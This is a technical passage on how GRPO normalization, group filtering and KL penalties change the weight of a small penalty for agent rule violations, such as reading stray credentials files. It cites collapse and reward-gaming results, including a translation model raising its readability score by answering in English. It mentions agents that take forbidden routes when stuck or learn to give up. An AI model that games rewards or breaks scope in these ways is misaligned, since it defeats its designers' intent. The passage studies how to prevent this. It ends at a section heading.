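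The size of these advantages is a better reason for concern. When every attempt at a hard task fails, the update provides no information about how to solve the task, but it favors at full strength whatever distinguished the clean attempts from the violating ones. If the agent tends to violate only after working on the problem for a while, the update favors giving up early. A model trained on many tasks it can't yet solve would be pushed this way repeatedly, and reducing p would not weaken the push.

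### What group filters do to the penalty

DAPO's filter prevents the amplification by removing every group whose task rewards are all equal, including those in which the violation penalty has its full effective weight of 1. In the remaining groups, the penalty size p usually matters again.

But the filter is poorly suited to discouraging violations. It removes the comparison between clean and violating successes, as noted earlier, and it keeps the group in which the only success came from a violation, where the violating attempt gets an advantage of +2.65. On prompts with a 95% success rate, the filter discards about two thirds of the groups, so a violation on an easy task will usually go unpenalized.

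The designer could instead filter on the total reward, after subtracting the penalty. This keeps groups whose attempts differ only in violations, but it also brings back the amplification, including the reinforcement of clean failures. A third option is to discard only the groups in which every attempt fails. This keeps the comparisons between clean and violating successes and removes the pressure to fail cleanly. But violations on tasks the model can't solve then have no consequences, and a stuck agent may be especially inclined to try a forbidden route.

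### The Dark Room experiments

*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (Wang, 2026) is the most extensive test of what a small extra reward can do under GRPO, and it also involves filtering and normalization. It reports 74 training runs, most of them with Qwen3 models of 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on ALFWorld. Wang, an independent researcher, published the study in July 2026 and registered many of its predictions before the runs finished. The results need replication because the study has a single author and most of the runs that test the mechanism used a single random seed.

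Wang's extra signal rewarded prediction. At each step the agent predicted a few features of its next observation and received 0.1 times the change in the prediction's score since the previous step. Over an episode the intermediate scores cancel, so the bonus totaled at most 0.1, a hundredth of the 10 earned for completing the task.

In a group where every attempt fails, however, the task reward is the same for all. Write k for the coefficient, $s_i$ for the prediction score that attempt i accumulated and $C_i$ for its invalid actions, which carried a small penalty p. The advantage is

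$$\hat A_i = \frac{k\,(s_i - \mu_s) - p\,(C_i - \mu_C)}{\sigma_{total}} \;\longrightarrow\; \frac{s_i - \mu_s}{\sigma_s} \quad \text{when } k\sigma_s \gg p\sigma_C,$$

which no longer contains k. If the penalty varies much more than the bonus, the result is $-(C_i - \mu_C)/\sigma_C$, which contains neither coefficient. Only when the two vary by similar amounts does their ratio matter. The cancellation also ends when the rewards vary so little that the constant added to σ dominates, but in Wang's software that constant was only $10^{-6}$.

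The software made the amplification worse by pooling the rewards of individual steps. With four attempts of up to 50 steps each, a pool could contain 200 values, and the largest possible advantage was about 14. If the software had pooled one reward per episode, the largest possible advantage would have been 1.5. Wang measured advantages of 5 to 9 in either direction in groups where every attempt failed.

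Wang trained the 4-billion-parameter model with coefficients of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1. The largest advantages were about 7.3, 9.1 and 7.2 respectively, showing no trend as the coefficient increased tenfold. All three runs ended with a success rate of 1% or less, compared with 49.5% for the run without the prediction reward.

The collapse occurred at all three model sizes and with groups of both 8 and 16 attempts. The success rate fell to zero at step 30 for the smallest model, step 85 for the middle one and step 65 for the largest. The collapsed agents predicted their next observation perfectly and used all 50 steps without completing the task. When Wang replayed a collapsed 1.7-billion-parameter model, it visited 1.25 locations per episode, compared with 4.6 for a healthy model, and repeated its previous action 93% of the time. The paper's title refers to an old puzzle about why a creature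 that wants to avoid surprises doesn't stay in a dark room.

The collapse was self-reinforcing. As the agent sought out predictable situations, it succeeded less often, so more groups contained only failures and the prediction reward determined more of the update. The share of these groups rose to 100% and stayed there in the two runs where Wang recorded it.

Removing only the division by the standard deviation raised the final success rate from 1.0% to 51.6%. A run without the division or the prediction reward reached 52.6%, so the prediction reward did not help. Keeping the division but discarding groups in which every attempt failed also prevented the collapse. That run discarded between 23% and 77% of the samples at each step and ended at 39.6%, about ten points below the ordinary run. In a larger evaluation with 140 games, it scored 40.7% against the ordinary run's 42.9%, so the filter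 may have lowered the success rate less than the training figures suggest.

Single runs of four other estimators suggest that GRPO collapsed because it divides by the standard deviation within small groups. Group-in-Group Policy Optimization, which also divides by a group's standard deviation, collapsed too. PPO did not collapse, and neither did a method that subtracts the group mean without dividing or one that divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch.

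Lowering the coefficient to zero early, before the agent's success began to fall, prevented the collapse, but lowering it slowly did not. Nothing Wang tried restored a model after it had collapsed. In one run, removing the division 70 steps after the first evaluation at zero was followed by eleven more evaluations at exactly zero.

Wang's rule warns of a collapse when three signs have all appeared: the randomness of the model's choices (its entropy) has declined, prediction accuracy has reached 0.95, and episodes have reached 95% of the maximum length. Falling entropy alone was unreliable because it also occurred in runs that were improving. Wang chose the thresholds on four collapsed runs and then applied the rule to fourteen others. It flagged all three collapses among them, 73, 53 and 13 steps ahead, and raised one false alarm among the eleven runs that didn't collapse. The test included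 only three collapses, and Wang did not apply the rule to the runs that finished later.

### From a prediction reward to a violation penalty

The same cancellation applies exactly to violation penalties, because it depends on the arithmetic and not on what the extra reward measures. Reducing p therefore won't weaken the effect of a violation penalty in groups where only the penalty varies.

Wang's own runs are the best evidence against expecting a violation penalty to cause the collapse. Every ordinary run included a penalty of 0.1 for invalid actions, which was pooled with the other rewards and went through the same division. Those runs also had many groups in which every attempt failed, yet none of them collapsed. This is likely because an agent can avoid such a penalty completely. Once it stops taking invalid actions, the penalty no longer varies, so the division has no differences in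 it to amplify. The prediction reward, by contrast, kept varying from step to step until the agent was already stuck. An agent can also avoid a violation penalty completely, at least if the permitted scope is clear and allows useful work.

The amplified penalty may have hurt performance even without causing collapse. In the 140-game evaluation, the run with neither the prediction reward nor the division reached 57.9%, compared with 42.9% for the ordinary run with the same seed. Amplified penalties for invalid actions could account for part of that difference. But removing the division also changes how much each task reward counts, and Wang's logs don't separate the two effects.

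A penalty is more dangerous when its detector is unreliable. Wang replaced the prediction reward with random numbers of the same variance, which the agent could not influence. The model didn't collapse, but its success rate ended at 23.4%, less than half that of the ordinary run. A detector that flags permitted calls at random adds the same kind of noise. In a group of eight successes with one false alarm, the flagged attempt gets a normalized advantage of −2.65 however small the penalty is. False alarms also continue after the agent stops committing violations.

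The collapsed agents also show that a low violation rate doesn't by itself mean success. In Wang's replay, only 0.5% of the collapsed model's actions were invalid, compared with 17.3% of the healthy model's. An agent that has learned to do almost nothing will commit few violations. Wang's warning rule would need changing to detect such an agent, because prediction accuracy has no direct counterpart here and an agent that avoids violations by giving up would have short episodes instead of long ones. A falling violation rate together with a growing share of groups in which every attempt fails would be a more natural signal, but Wang's experiments didn't test it.

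## Normalization choices that keep the penalty's weight steady

GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, so the same penalty of 0.2 can produce an advantage gap between clean and violating successes of 0.44 in one group and 2.31 in another. A designer can leave out the division, or normalize the task reward and the violations separately before combining them. The table shows the gap under each choice for groups of eight attempts, with at most one violation per attempt.

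| Normalization | 4 succeed, 2 of them violating | 8 succeed, 2 violating | 8 succeed, 1 violating | 8 succeed, 4 violating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.44 | 2.31 | 3.02 | 2.00 |
| Mean only | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Separate, violations weighted by 0.2 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

### Subtracting only the mean

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, removed the division by σ from GRPO, along with the division by episode length, and called the result Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"). They objected that dividing by σ gives extra weight to questions the model almost always or almost never answers correctly. Without it, the advantage is

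$$\hat A_i = (R_i - \mu_R) - p\,(C_i - \mu_C),$$

so one more violation always costs exactly p. In the mixed group, the clean successes get +0.55, the violating ones +0.35 and the failures −0.45. When all eight attempts succeed and two violate, the clean ones get +0.05 and the violating ones −0.15.

The all-success group now has much less influence on the model. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove that, for right-or-wrong rewards, the size of the update is exactly σ when the advantages are not divided by σ. In the example, the typical (root-mean-square) advantage is 0.46 in the mixed group and 0.09 in the all-success group. A coefficient of 0.2 implies this smaller signal, but it may be too weak to teach the rule.

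Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) report a failure of this kind in *GDPO*. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to call tools, with a reward of 0 or 1 for correct format and between −3 and 3 for correct calls. Averaged over five runs, the model produced the correct format in 76.3% of cases when trained with GRPO, but in 0% when trained with GRPO without the division. Average accuracy was similar, at 30.2% and 29.3% respectively.

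They attribute the failure to unstable training. The scale of the rewards suggests another explanation, which they did not test. When all attempts at a question do equally well on the calls themselves, the division gives the format reward its full strength, and removing the division takes that boost away. The format reward can differ by at most 1 between attempts and the other reward by 6, which is about the same imbalance as between a violation penalty of 0.2 and a task reward of 1. A designer who drops the division may therefore need a larger p. In Wang's experiments, however, the same boost made the model collapse because the small reward favoured unwanted behaviour.

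### Normalizing the task reward and the violations separately

Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, normalize each reward by its own mean and standard deviation and then add the results. GDPO does the same before a further step over the whole batch, and so does the Constrained GRPO of Girgis and colleagues. For one task reward and one kind of violation, the advantage is

$$\hat A_i = z^R_i - p\,z^C_i = \frac{R_i - \mu_R}{\sigma_R} - p\,\frac{C_i - \mu_C}{\sigma_C}.$$

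If a share v of the attempts violates once, then $\sigma_C = \sqrt{v(1-v)}$ and the gap is

$$\frac{p}{\sqrt{v(1-v)}}.$$

The gap between violating and clean attempts no longer depends on how many attempts succeed, but it still depends on how many violate. In groups of eight, it stays between 0.40 and 0.60, whereas under ordinary GRPO it can range from 0.33 to 3.02. The gap can vary more in larger groups. With one violator in a group of 64, it is 1.61.

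Separate normalization also changes how much a violation costs compared with what a success earns. In ordinary GRPO and Dr. GRPO, that ratio is always p within a group, so a violation pays if it raises the chance of success by more than 0.2. With separate normalization, treating the standard deviations as fixed, a violation pays if it raises the chance by more than

$$p\,\frac{\sigma_R}{\sigma_C}.$$

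This threshold is 0.30 when half the attempts succeed and one in eight violates, but only 0.13 when one in eight succeeds and half violate. The deterrent is therefore weakest on hard tasks where the model already violates often.

Separate normalization also doesn't solve the problem of one attempt with many violations. In the earlier group, with ten violations in one attempt, one in another and none in the other six, $\sigma_C$ is about 3.3. Dividing by it shrinks the gap between one violation and none to 0.06, compared with 0.20 when the designer subtracts only the mean, so a cap on the summed penalty is still useful.

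Girgis and colleagues say openly that their method does not exactly preserve the original objective. For a single prompt, the original objective is s − pv, where s is the chance of success and v the chance of a violation. In very large groups, separate normalization follows the gradient of a different function:

$$\frac{\nabla s}{\sqrt{s(1-s)}} - p\,\frac{\nabla v}{\sqrt{v(1-v)}} = \nabla\big(2\arcsin\sqrt{s} - 2p\arcsin\sqrt{v}\big).$$

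Reducing violations from 1% to zero raises the original objective by 0.002, the same as reducing them from 50% to 49%. It raises the new objective by 0.040, ten times as much as going from 50% to 49% does. This is arguably an improvement for a rule the designer never wants the model to break, although groups of eight limit the effect. However, p no longer equals the amount of task reward that offsets one violation.

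### What batch-wide scaling couples

Liu, Chen and colleagues note that reinforcement learning software has traditionally normalized advantages over a whole batch. A designer can combine batch normalization with either remedy. GDPO, for example, normalizes each reward separately and adds up the results, then subtracts the batch's mean and divides by the batch's standard deviation. Liu and colleagues added the batch normalization so that advantages don't grow with the number of rewards, and found that training occasionally failed to converge without it.

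The batch's standard deviation is the same for every group, so it cannot make a violation count more in one group than in another. But the gap now depends on the other prompts in the batch. In the table, every group has two violating successes, and the remaining attempts are either mixed (two clean successes and four clean failures) or all successful.

| Share of groups with mixed results | Gap: mean only, then batch scaling | Gap: separate, then batch scaling |
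|---|---|---|
| All | 0.44 | 0.51 |
| Half | 0.61 | 0.71 |
| One in ten | 1.21 | 1.35 |
| None | 2.31 | 2.31 |

As the model gets better at its tasks, the penalty grows even though p and the rate of violations stay the same. In the bottom row, only the penalties differ between attempts, so p cancels as it does within a single group under GRPO.

Dividing all the advantages in a batch by the same number works like changing the learning rate, because it doesn't change the balance between rewards and penalties. It does change their weight relative to terms outside the advantage, including the KL term, so a designer who changes the normalization should also retune β. It could also amplify false alarms late in training, when the model solves nearly every task and most of the remaining differences in score come from a faulty detector.

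### The theorem on the shared denominator

Girgis and colleagues studied penalties whose coefficient is a multiplier λ that training adjusts to keep violations below a limit. For this to work, raising λ should strengthen the penalty and do little else. Their theorem shows how GRPO's division interferes with this.

Suppose the designer combines the rewards first, as $S_i = \lambda_R R_i - \lambda C_i$, and then normalizes. Let $U_i$ be the direction of parameter change that makes episode i more likely. Define

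$$N_R = \frac{1}{G}\sum_i (R_i - \mu_R)\,U_i, \qquad N_C = \frac{1}{G}\sum_i (C_i - \mu_C)\,U_i.$$

$N_R$ is the direction that increases task reward and $N_C$ the direction that increases violations. Leaving out the clip, the group's update is

$$g = \frac{\lambda_R N_R - \lambda N_C}{\sigma_S}.$$

For a given group of episodes, $N_R$ and $N_C$ are fixed, so λ matters only through its place in the numerator and its effect on $\sigma_S$. A small increase in λ changes the numerator by $-N_C$ per unit, as the designer intends. It also changes the denominator, at a rate of

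$$\frac{\partial \sigma_S}{\partial \lambda} = -\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(S, C)}{\sigma_S}.$$

The quotient rule combines the two:

$$\frac{\partial g}{\partial \lambda} = -\frac{N_C}{\sigma_S} + \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(S, C)}{\sigma_S^2}\, g.$$

The last term rescales the group's whole update, including the part from the task reward. If violating attempts have below-average total rewards, the covariance is negative and a larger λ shrinks the update. If they have above-average total rewards, as in the mixed group, a larger λ enlarges it.

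In the mixed group, doubling the coefficient from 0.2 to 0.4 reduces $\sigma_S$ from 0.456 to 0.424. The advantage gap between clean and violating successes more than doubles, from 0.44 to 0.94, and the advantage of a clean success rises from 1.21 to 1.41. In the all-success group, $\sigma_S$ doubles with the coefficient, so the advantages stay the same. Because each group rescales by a different factor, the direction of the total update over a batch also changes.

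With separate normalization, the update is $\lambda_R N_R/\sigma_R - \lambda N_C/\sigma_C$. Neither denominator contains λ, so doubling λ exactly doubles the penalty term in every group and leaves the task term unchanged.

One interaction remains in Constrained GRPO by design. Its weights always add up to one, so raising λ lowers $\lambda_R$. The theorem includes a term for this, which is zero when the designer combines the rewards before normalizing, because scaling both weights by the same factor doesn't change GRPO's advantages.

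### Constrained GRPO's experiments

The simplest experiment used a 10-by-10 grid, where a small neural network had to reach a goal without stepping on lava or running its battery low. A fifth of the tiles were lava. Girgis and colleagues trained the network for 512,000 episodes in groups of eight, over five random seeds, with a limit of 1% on each kind of violation. When they combined the rewards before normalizing them, both violation rates fell almost to zero early in training, although the multipliers stayed small. When they normalized the rewards separately, the rates settled near the limits, and results varied less between seeds.

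Pushing violations below the limit made the agent reach the goal less often. Another test, with fixed weights instead of multipliers, shows the effect more directly. When Girgis and colleagues combined the rewards before normalizing them, even a weight of 0.01 on lava reduced lava visits nearly to the minimum. When they normalized each reward separately, visits fell gradually as the weight increased. These results agree with the algebra, in which a tiny penalty in the combined reward has its full effect whenever the task rewards in a group are equal.

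They then trained a 3-billion-parameter vision-language model to plan four seconds of driving on NAVSIM, a benchmark with about 103,000 training scenarios. The constraints were to avoid at-fault collisions, stay on the drivable area and drive in the right direction, each in 99% of cases. The benchmark's overall score is zero for any scene in which the car breaks a hard rule. The last three columns of the table are for real scenes.

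| Method | Score, real scenes | Score, synthetic scenes | No at-fault collision | On drivable area | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained GRPO, rewards combined first | 0.743 | 0.436 | 95.5% | 88.7% | 0.868 |
| Constrained GRPO, separate | 0.774 | 0.516 | 95.7% | 92.8% | 0.796 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.737 | 0.536 | 98.6% | 89.1% | 0.721 |

PPO-Lagrangian, which is PPO with a multiplier for each constraint, had the best score on synthetic scenes and far fewer collisions, but it made the least progress along the route. Normalizing the rewards separately worked better than combining them first on both sets of scenes, and also in two comparisons with fixed weights. Separate normalization still missed the 99% targets for avoiding collisions and staying in the drivable area. When the rewards were combined first, the multiplier for the drivable area rose almost to its maximum and compliance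 still fell short, while the model kept improving its progress along the route instead.

The third experiment used GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. The main reward was for short answers, and the constraints required the answer to be correct, in the right format and an integer. The table gives the share of correct answers for three model sizes.

| Method | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
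| PPO-Lagrangian | 60.4% | 64.2% | 89.1% |
| GDPO | 62.9% | 77.0% | 76.8% |
| Constrained GRPO, rewards combined first | 64.0% | 75.1% | 73.1% |
| Constrained GRPO, separate | 71.2% | 80.2% | 88.7% |

At 7 billion parameters, PPO-Lagrangian was slightly more accurate than Constrained GRPO, but its answers were longer, averaging 328 tokens against 257. When the rewards were combined before normalization, answers shrank to 120 tokens and accuracy dropped by about 16 points. The comparison with GDPO is weaker evidence about normalization, because GDPO weighted the rewards without constraints.

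*SafeDojo* (2026) applies the same separate normalization, with a multiplier, to robot arms that must avoid obstacles. In one simulated benchmark, it raised the share of tasks completed without a collision by 8.25 percentage points over the best alternative. It also learns from imagined video instead of real trials, so normalization alone may not explain the gain.

### Results from translation, tool use and mathematics

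Ichihara and colleagues show that, if the rewards are uncorrelated, each reward's effective weight under GRPO equals its correlation with the advantage. Removing GRPO's division by the standard deviation, as Dr. GRPO does, leaves these correlations unchanged. Normalizing each of the K rewards separately makes every correlation $1/\sqrt{K}$ in the limit of large groups.

In the main MO-GRPO experiment, models translated English into Japanese and were rewarded for accuracy and readability. A Llama model with 3 billion parameters trained with GRPO raised its readability score from 0.67 to 0.90 by writing in English instead of Japanese, while its accuracy fell from 0.65 to 0.60. Training with MO-GRPO produced scores of 0.69 for readability and 0.66 for accuracy. A judge model preferred MO-GRPO's translations to the untrained model's in 68.8% of cases, compared with 42.6% for Dr. GRPO and 35.6%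 for GRPO.

For Chinese, Ichihara and colleagues tested something close to a violation penalty, a large penalty for outputs that weren't in Chinese. Without it, 68.7% of outputs were in the wrong language with GRPO, 70.7% with Dr. GRPO and 5.6% with MO-GRPO. Adding it reduced these shares to 1.2%, 1.2% and 0.6%. A large penalty tied to a clear rule therefore reduced wrong-language outputs more than the choice of normalization did.

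They also tried fixing each reward's mean and standard deviation in advance, using older translation data, instead of recomputing them for each group. This prevented the degenerate translations almost as well. They conclude that a reasonable scale matters more than normalizing within each group, although fixed values made learning unstable when the data came from different domains. The designer sets a violation penalty's scale anyway, so this result favours subtracting only the mean and choosing p carefully.

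On an instruction-following task with two conflicting rewards, MO-GRPO left both almost exactly where they started. Ichihara and colleagues consider this the right outcome for conflicting goals, but a model that had hardly learned anything would produce the same result. They gave all rewards equal weight and left weighted versions to future work, so their experiments don't test a coefficient such as 0.2.

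The GDPO experiments vary the weights. In the tool-calling task described above, GDPO raised average accuracy from GRPO's 30.2% to 32.8% and correct format from 76.3% to 80.7%. The gains were smaller for a 3-billion-parameter model, at 1.7 points for accuracy and 0.6 for format. On mathematics, Liu and colleagues rewarded answers for being correct and for being at most 4,000 tokens long. A 7-billion-parameter model trained with GDPO solved 53.1% of American Invitational Mathematics Examination problems and exceeded the length limit in 0.2% of answers, compared with 50.2% and 2.1% with GRPO.

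The length limit resembles a violation rule because an answer either respects it or doesn't. With either method, reducing the limit's weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 barely changed how often answers to the examination problems were too long, and only a weight of 0.25 had a clear effect. So even with separate normalization, a coefficient may be a poor control for a rule that is much easier to satisfy than the task.

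Liu and colleagues got more predictable control by giving the length reward only for correct answers. With GDPO, accuracy on the examination problems rose to 57.7%, though 12.3% of answers now exceeded the limit. The same design suits violations poorly, because a reward for staying within scope that applied only to successful attempts would give failed attempts the same score whether or not they committed a violation.

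### The case for dividing by the standard deviation

Ge, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, defend dividing by σ as a way to choose the step size. Gradient methods can safely take larger steps where the slope of the objective changes slowly. Ge and colleagues prove that, for a right-or-wrong reward, the slope near the current model changes at a rate of at most a constant times σ. Dividing by σ therefore takes larger steps on prompts where the slope is steadier.

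Their bound on convergence is better than the one for plain mean subtraction if σ, averaged over prompts and training steps, is below 0.4. For right-or-wrong rewards, σ is at most 0.5. The proof assumes one correct answer per question, a simplified model, exact gradients, and prompts whose updates don't interfere with one another. They measured little interference at the start of training, but it grew as training went on.

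In experiments with a 1.5-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, the division made little difference for the first 100 steps. By step 300 it had raised training accuracy by about 3 points on easy problems and 7 on hard ones, but the lead then narrowed. With a 7-billion-parameter model that could already solve most of its training problems, the methods' final results were statistically indistinguishable. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) found that the division generally worsened final performance on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle.

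The defence applies to violation penalties only if training on one prompt doesn't affect behaviour on others. In an all-success group, the best step for that prompt alone does not depend on p, because scaling an objective doesn't move its optimum. The extra weight on that group would do no harm if every prompt had its own parameters, but a habit such as searching for credentials can carry over from one task to another. The groups' relative weights then determine how strongly each task shapes that habit.

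Ge and colleagues propose IS-GRPO, a variant that avoids this difficulty. It selects prompts in proportion to their σ and still divides each update by σ. These effects cancel on average, so the overall direction matches that of the undivided gradient. A designer could apply this to the total reward, so that an all-success group with a few violations would come up less often but have a larger effect each time. However, σ has to be estimated from past attempts, and a prompt on which violations are rare may appear to have a σ of zero.

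### Selecting the form in training software

Liu and colleagues provide GDPO implementations for the training libraries TRL, verl and NeMo-RL. However, a library's implementation may differ from the method it is named after. Ichihara and colleagues note that the Dr. GRPO option in TRL 0.16.1 removed the division by σ but kept the division by length, although the original method removes both.

A designer can check the advantage calculation by running it on two groups of eight rewards from the running example: the mixed group, and the group of eight successes with two violations. Under GRPO's usual normalization, the gap between clean and violating successes is 0.44 in the first group and 2.31 in the second. The gap is 0.20 in both groups if the software only subtracts the mean, and 0.46 in both if it uses separate normalization. Software that computes the standard deviation with G − 1, as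 the worked examples for GDPO do, gives 0.41 and 2.16 for the usual form and 0.43 for the separate one. If the gaps are equal but change when other groups join the batch, the software is also scaling over the batch.

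## How the KL penalty competes with the violation penalty

The KL penalty discourages every departure from the reference policy, including changes the designer wants, such as no longer reading stray credentials files. The effect of the violation penalty p therefore depends on the KL coefficient β. It also depends on σ, the standard deviation of rewards within a group, because GRPO divides the rewards, but not the KL penalty, by σ.

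### The best policy under both penalties

Suppose first that training maximizes the expected reward minus β times the KL divergence, without any normalization. For one prompt, let r(y) be the total reward of episode y, with any violation penalty already subtracted. The objective is

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\Big[r(y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{ref}(y)}\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_y \pi(y) = 1.$$

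Give the constraint a Lagrange multiplier ν and set the derivative with respect to each π(y) to zero:

$$r(y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{ref}(y)} - \beta - \nu = 0.$$

The last two terms are the same for every episode, so

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{ref}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

The best policy is the reference policy with each episode reweighted by the exponential of its reward divided by β. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also proves this standard result. For an agent, the result assumes that the tools reply predictably, since the model can't change the probabilities of their replies.

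Now compare two attempts at the repair task with the same task outcome, one of which reads the credentials file. Their rewards differ by p, so

$$\frac{\pi^*(\text{violating})}{\pi^*(\text{clean})} = \frac{\pi_{ref}(\text{violating})}{\pi_{ref}(\text{clean})}\, e^{-p/\beta}.$$

The penalty p multiplies the odds of violating by $e^{-p/\beta}$. With p at 0.2, this factor is 0.007 if β is 0.04, as in *DeepSeekMath*, and 0.37 if β is 0.2. Doubling both p and β leaves the factor unchanged. The table shows the resulting violation rates.

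| Reference policy's violation rate | Rate at β = 0.04 | Rate at β = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.007% | 0.37% |
| 10% | 0.07% | 3.9% |
| 50% | 0.67% | 27% |
| 90% | 5.7% | 77% |

The penalty p must therefore be larger when the reference policy violates more often. With β at 0.04, reducing the violation rate to 1% requires a p of about 0.10 if the reference policy violates in 10% of attempts and about 0.27 if it violates in 90%.

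A low β gives no such protection when the outcomes differ. A violating success scores 0.8 and a clean failure scores 0, so at β = 0.04 the optimal policy multiplies the odds of the violating success relative to the clean failure by $e^{20}$, or nearly 500 million. If a task can only be solved by committing a violation, lowering β makes the optimal policy commit it more often.

### What GRPO's KL estimate does to the gradient

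GRPO's per-token estimate of the KL divergence is correct on average, but training uses its gradient, and Yao and colleagues show that the average gradient is not that of the divergence it estimates. It works out as

$$-\sum_a \pi_{ref}(a)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a),$$

which is the gradient of the forward divergence, $D_{KL}[\pi_{ref} \,\|\, \pi_\theta]$, with the two policies swapped. The forward divergence is large when the model has given up something the reference policy used to do. The reverse divergence, the one in the objective above, is large when the model does something the reference policy rarely did.

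For a violation penalty this matters a good deal. Consider a single call, hold the rest of the episode fixed, and let Q(a) be the expected reward after choosing a. With the forward divergence, the update is zero when

$$\pi(a) = \frac{\beta\, \pi_{ref}(a)}{C - Q(a)},$$

where the constant C makes the probabilities add up to one. The exponential has gone. The table compares the two resting points at β = 0.04.

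| Situation | Reference policy's rate | Reverse divergence | Forward divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The violation doesn't help, and p = 0.2 | 10% | 0.07% | 1.7% |
| The violation raises the chance of success by 0.1, with no penalty | 0.1% | 1.2% | 60% |

In the top row, the reference policy made a violating call in a tenth of attempts. The forward divergence grows without limit as the model's probability of making that call approaches zero, which discourages the model from eliminating the violation. In the bottom row, the reference policy almost never violates, so the forward divergence reflects little more than the clean call's loss of probability. GRPO's usual KL term therefore does more to preserve old violations than to prevent new ones.

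These figures assume fresh samples for every update and advantages that are not divided by σ. A real run may stop well short of either resting point, since a call with a probability of 0.1% rarely appears in a group of eight. The mismatch is easy to fix. Yao and colleagues describe an option in the training library verl that reports the usual estimate but uses the gradient of half the squared log ratio, which on fresh samples matches the gradient of the reverse divergence on average.

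### Why β behaves like β times σ

With normalized advantages, an episode's reward and KL terms combine as

$$\frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma} - \beta D_i = \frac{1}{\sigma}\big[(r_i - \mu) - \beta\sigma\, D_i\big],$$

where $D_i$ stands for the episode's KL cost. The factor outside the brackets scales the group's whole contribution. Inside them, the rewards are back on their original scale and the KL coefficient has become βσ.

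At β = 0.04, this effective coefficient is about 0.018 in the mixed group of eight, where σ is 0.46, and about 0.0035 in the group of eight successes with two violations, where σ is 0.087. The ratio of p to the effective coefficient is then 11 in the mixed group and 58 in the other, compared with 5 if the designer doesn't divide by σ. In the all-success group, σ is itself proportional to p, so

$$\frac{p}{\beta\sigma} = \frac{1}{\beta\,\sigma_C}.$$

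Raising p does nothing there to help the violation penalty against the KL term. Lowering β does.

The exponential formula cannot predict the final violation rate from βσ, because σ changes with the policy. If every attempt succeeds and the violation rate falls from 25% to 1%, σ in a very large group falls from 0.087 to 0.020, and the KL term weakens accordingly. But at a 1% violation rate, most groups of eight contain no violation, and in those groups only the KL term acts on the model. βσ describes the balance within one group at one moment, but all groups share the same parameters.

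If a designer switches to subtracting only the mean and leaves β unchanged, the KL term becomes about 2.2 times as strong relative to the rewards in the mixed group and 11.5 times as strong in the all-success group, because the rewards are no longer divided by σ. A violation penalty that worked before the switch may then stop working.

Kaddour (2026), in *Target Policy Optimization*, makes the link between σ and the exponential explicit. His method computes a target distribution over the sampled attempts, in which each attempt's probability is proportional to

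$$\pi_{old}(y_i)\, \exp\Big(\frac{r_i - \mu}{\eta\,\sigma}\Big),$$

and then trains the model towards it. The coefficient on the original rewards is ησ, with η set to 1. The anchor is the model that produced the samples, not a fixed reference policy, so the formula describes one round of training and not a final state. With the running example's penalty, one round would multiply the odds of a violating success against a clean one by 0.64 in the mixed group and by 0.10 in the all-success group. Kaddour standardizes the scores on purpose, so that rewards of 1, 0 and −1 have the same effect as 100, 0 and −100. For a violation penalty, though, the size of the difference is exactly what the designer chose.

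### KL in the loss and KL in the reward

The alternative is to subtract the KL cost from each episode's reward before normalizing:

$$\tilde r_i = r_i - \beta D_i, \qquad \hat A_i = \frac{\tilde r_i - \tilde\mu}{\tilde\sigma}, \qquad D_i = \sum_t \log\frac{\pi_\theta(o_{i,t})}{\pi_{ref}(o_{i,t})}.$$

The division now applies to the task reward, the violation penalty and the KL cost, so the ratio p/β keeps its original meaning within a group.

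Yao and colleagues regard this placement as wrong. Their starting point is that GRPO's division turns a right-or-wrong reward with success rate q into the objective $2\arcsin\sqrt{q}$, the same transformation that appears under separate normalization. They want that objective minus β times the KL divergence. Subtracting the KL cost before the division multiplies its gradient by an unwanted factor of

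$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{q(1-q)}},$$

which is 2 at a success rate of 0.5 and 4.6 at 0.95. (These values are exact only if the KL cost barely varies within the group.) Whether the factor is an error depends on the objective, however. A designer who wants plain reward minus β times KL gets the right balance on each prompt from this placement, and only the weight of the prompt as a whole is off.

There is a better reason to avoid it. When every attempt in a group has the same reward, β cancels:

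$$\hat A_i = -\frac{D_i - \mu_D}{\sigma_D}.$$

The update then favours the attempts that stayed closest to the reference policy, and it does so at full strength however small β is. The log ratios can also add up to a large total over 8,000 tokens. If $D_i$ differs by 5 between two attempts and β is 0.04, their rewards differ by 0.2, which is as large as the violation penalty.

When Yao and colleagues put the KL penalty in the reward, training collapsed for all three models. They attribute the collapse to the distorted objective. The cancellation in groups with equal rewards is the extreme case of that distortion. It resembles what happened with Wang's prediction reward, but Yao and colleagues did not test it separately.

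Their own method, FRPO, keeps the ordinary advantage and then subtracts the KL cost of the current token and all later ones:

$$\hat A_{i,t} = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma} - \beta \sum_{j \ge t} \log\frac{\pi_\theta(o_{i,j})}{\pi_{ref}(o_{i,j})}.$$

The usual KL term in the loss penalizes a token only for its own departure from the reference policy. But a token also affects what text comes next, so the correct gradient of the KL penalty includes its effect on later departures. Suppose that after declining to read the credentials, the model debugs in a way the reference policy rarely would, and the later log ratios add up to 5 more than they would have after reading the file. With β at 0.04, FRPO then subtracts an extra 0.2 from the advantage of declining, which is nearly half of the 0.44 advantage gap in the mixed group. Including these later terms is more accurate, but it can weaken the effect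 of the violation penalty at the call where the model chooses whether to read the credentials. FRPO also doesn't divide the KL penalty by σ, so the penalty's effective coefficient still varies with σ.

### A driving planner with rare collisions

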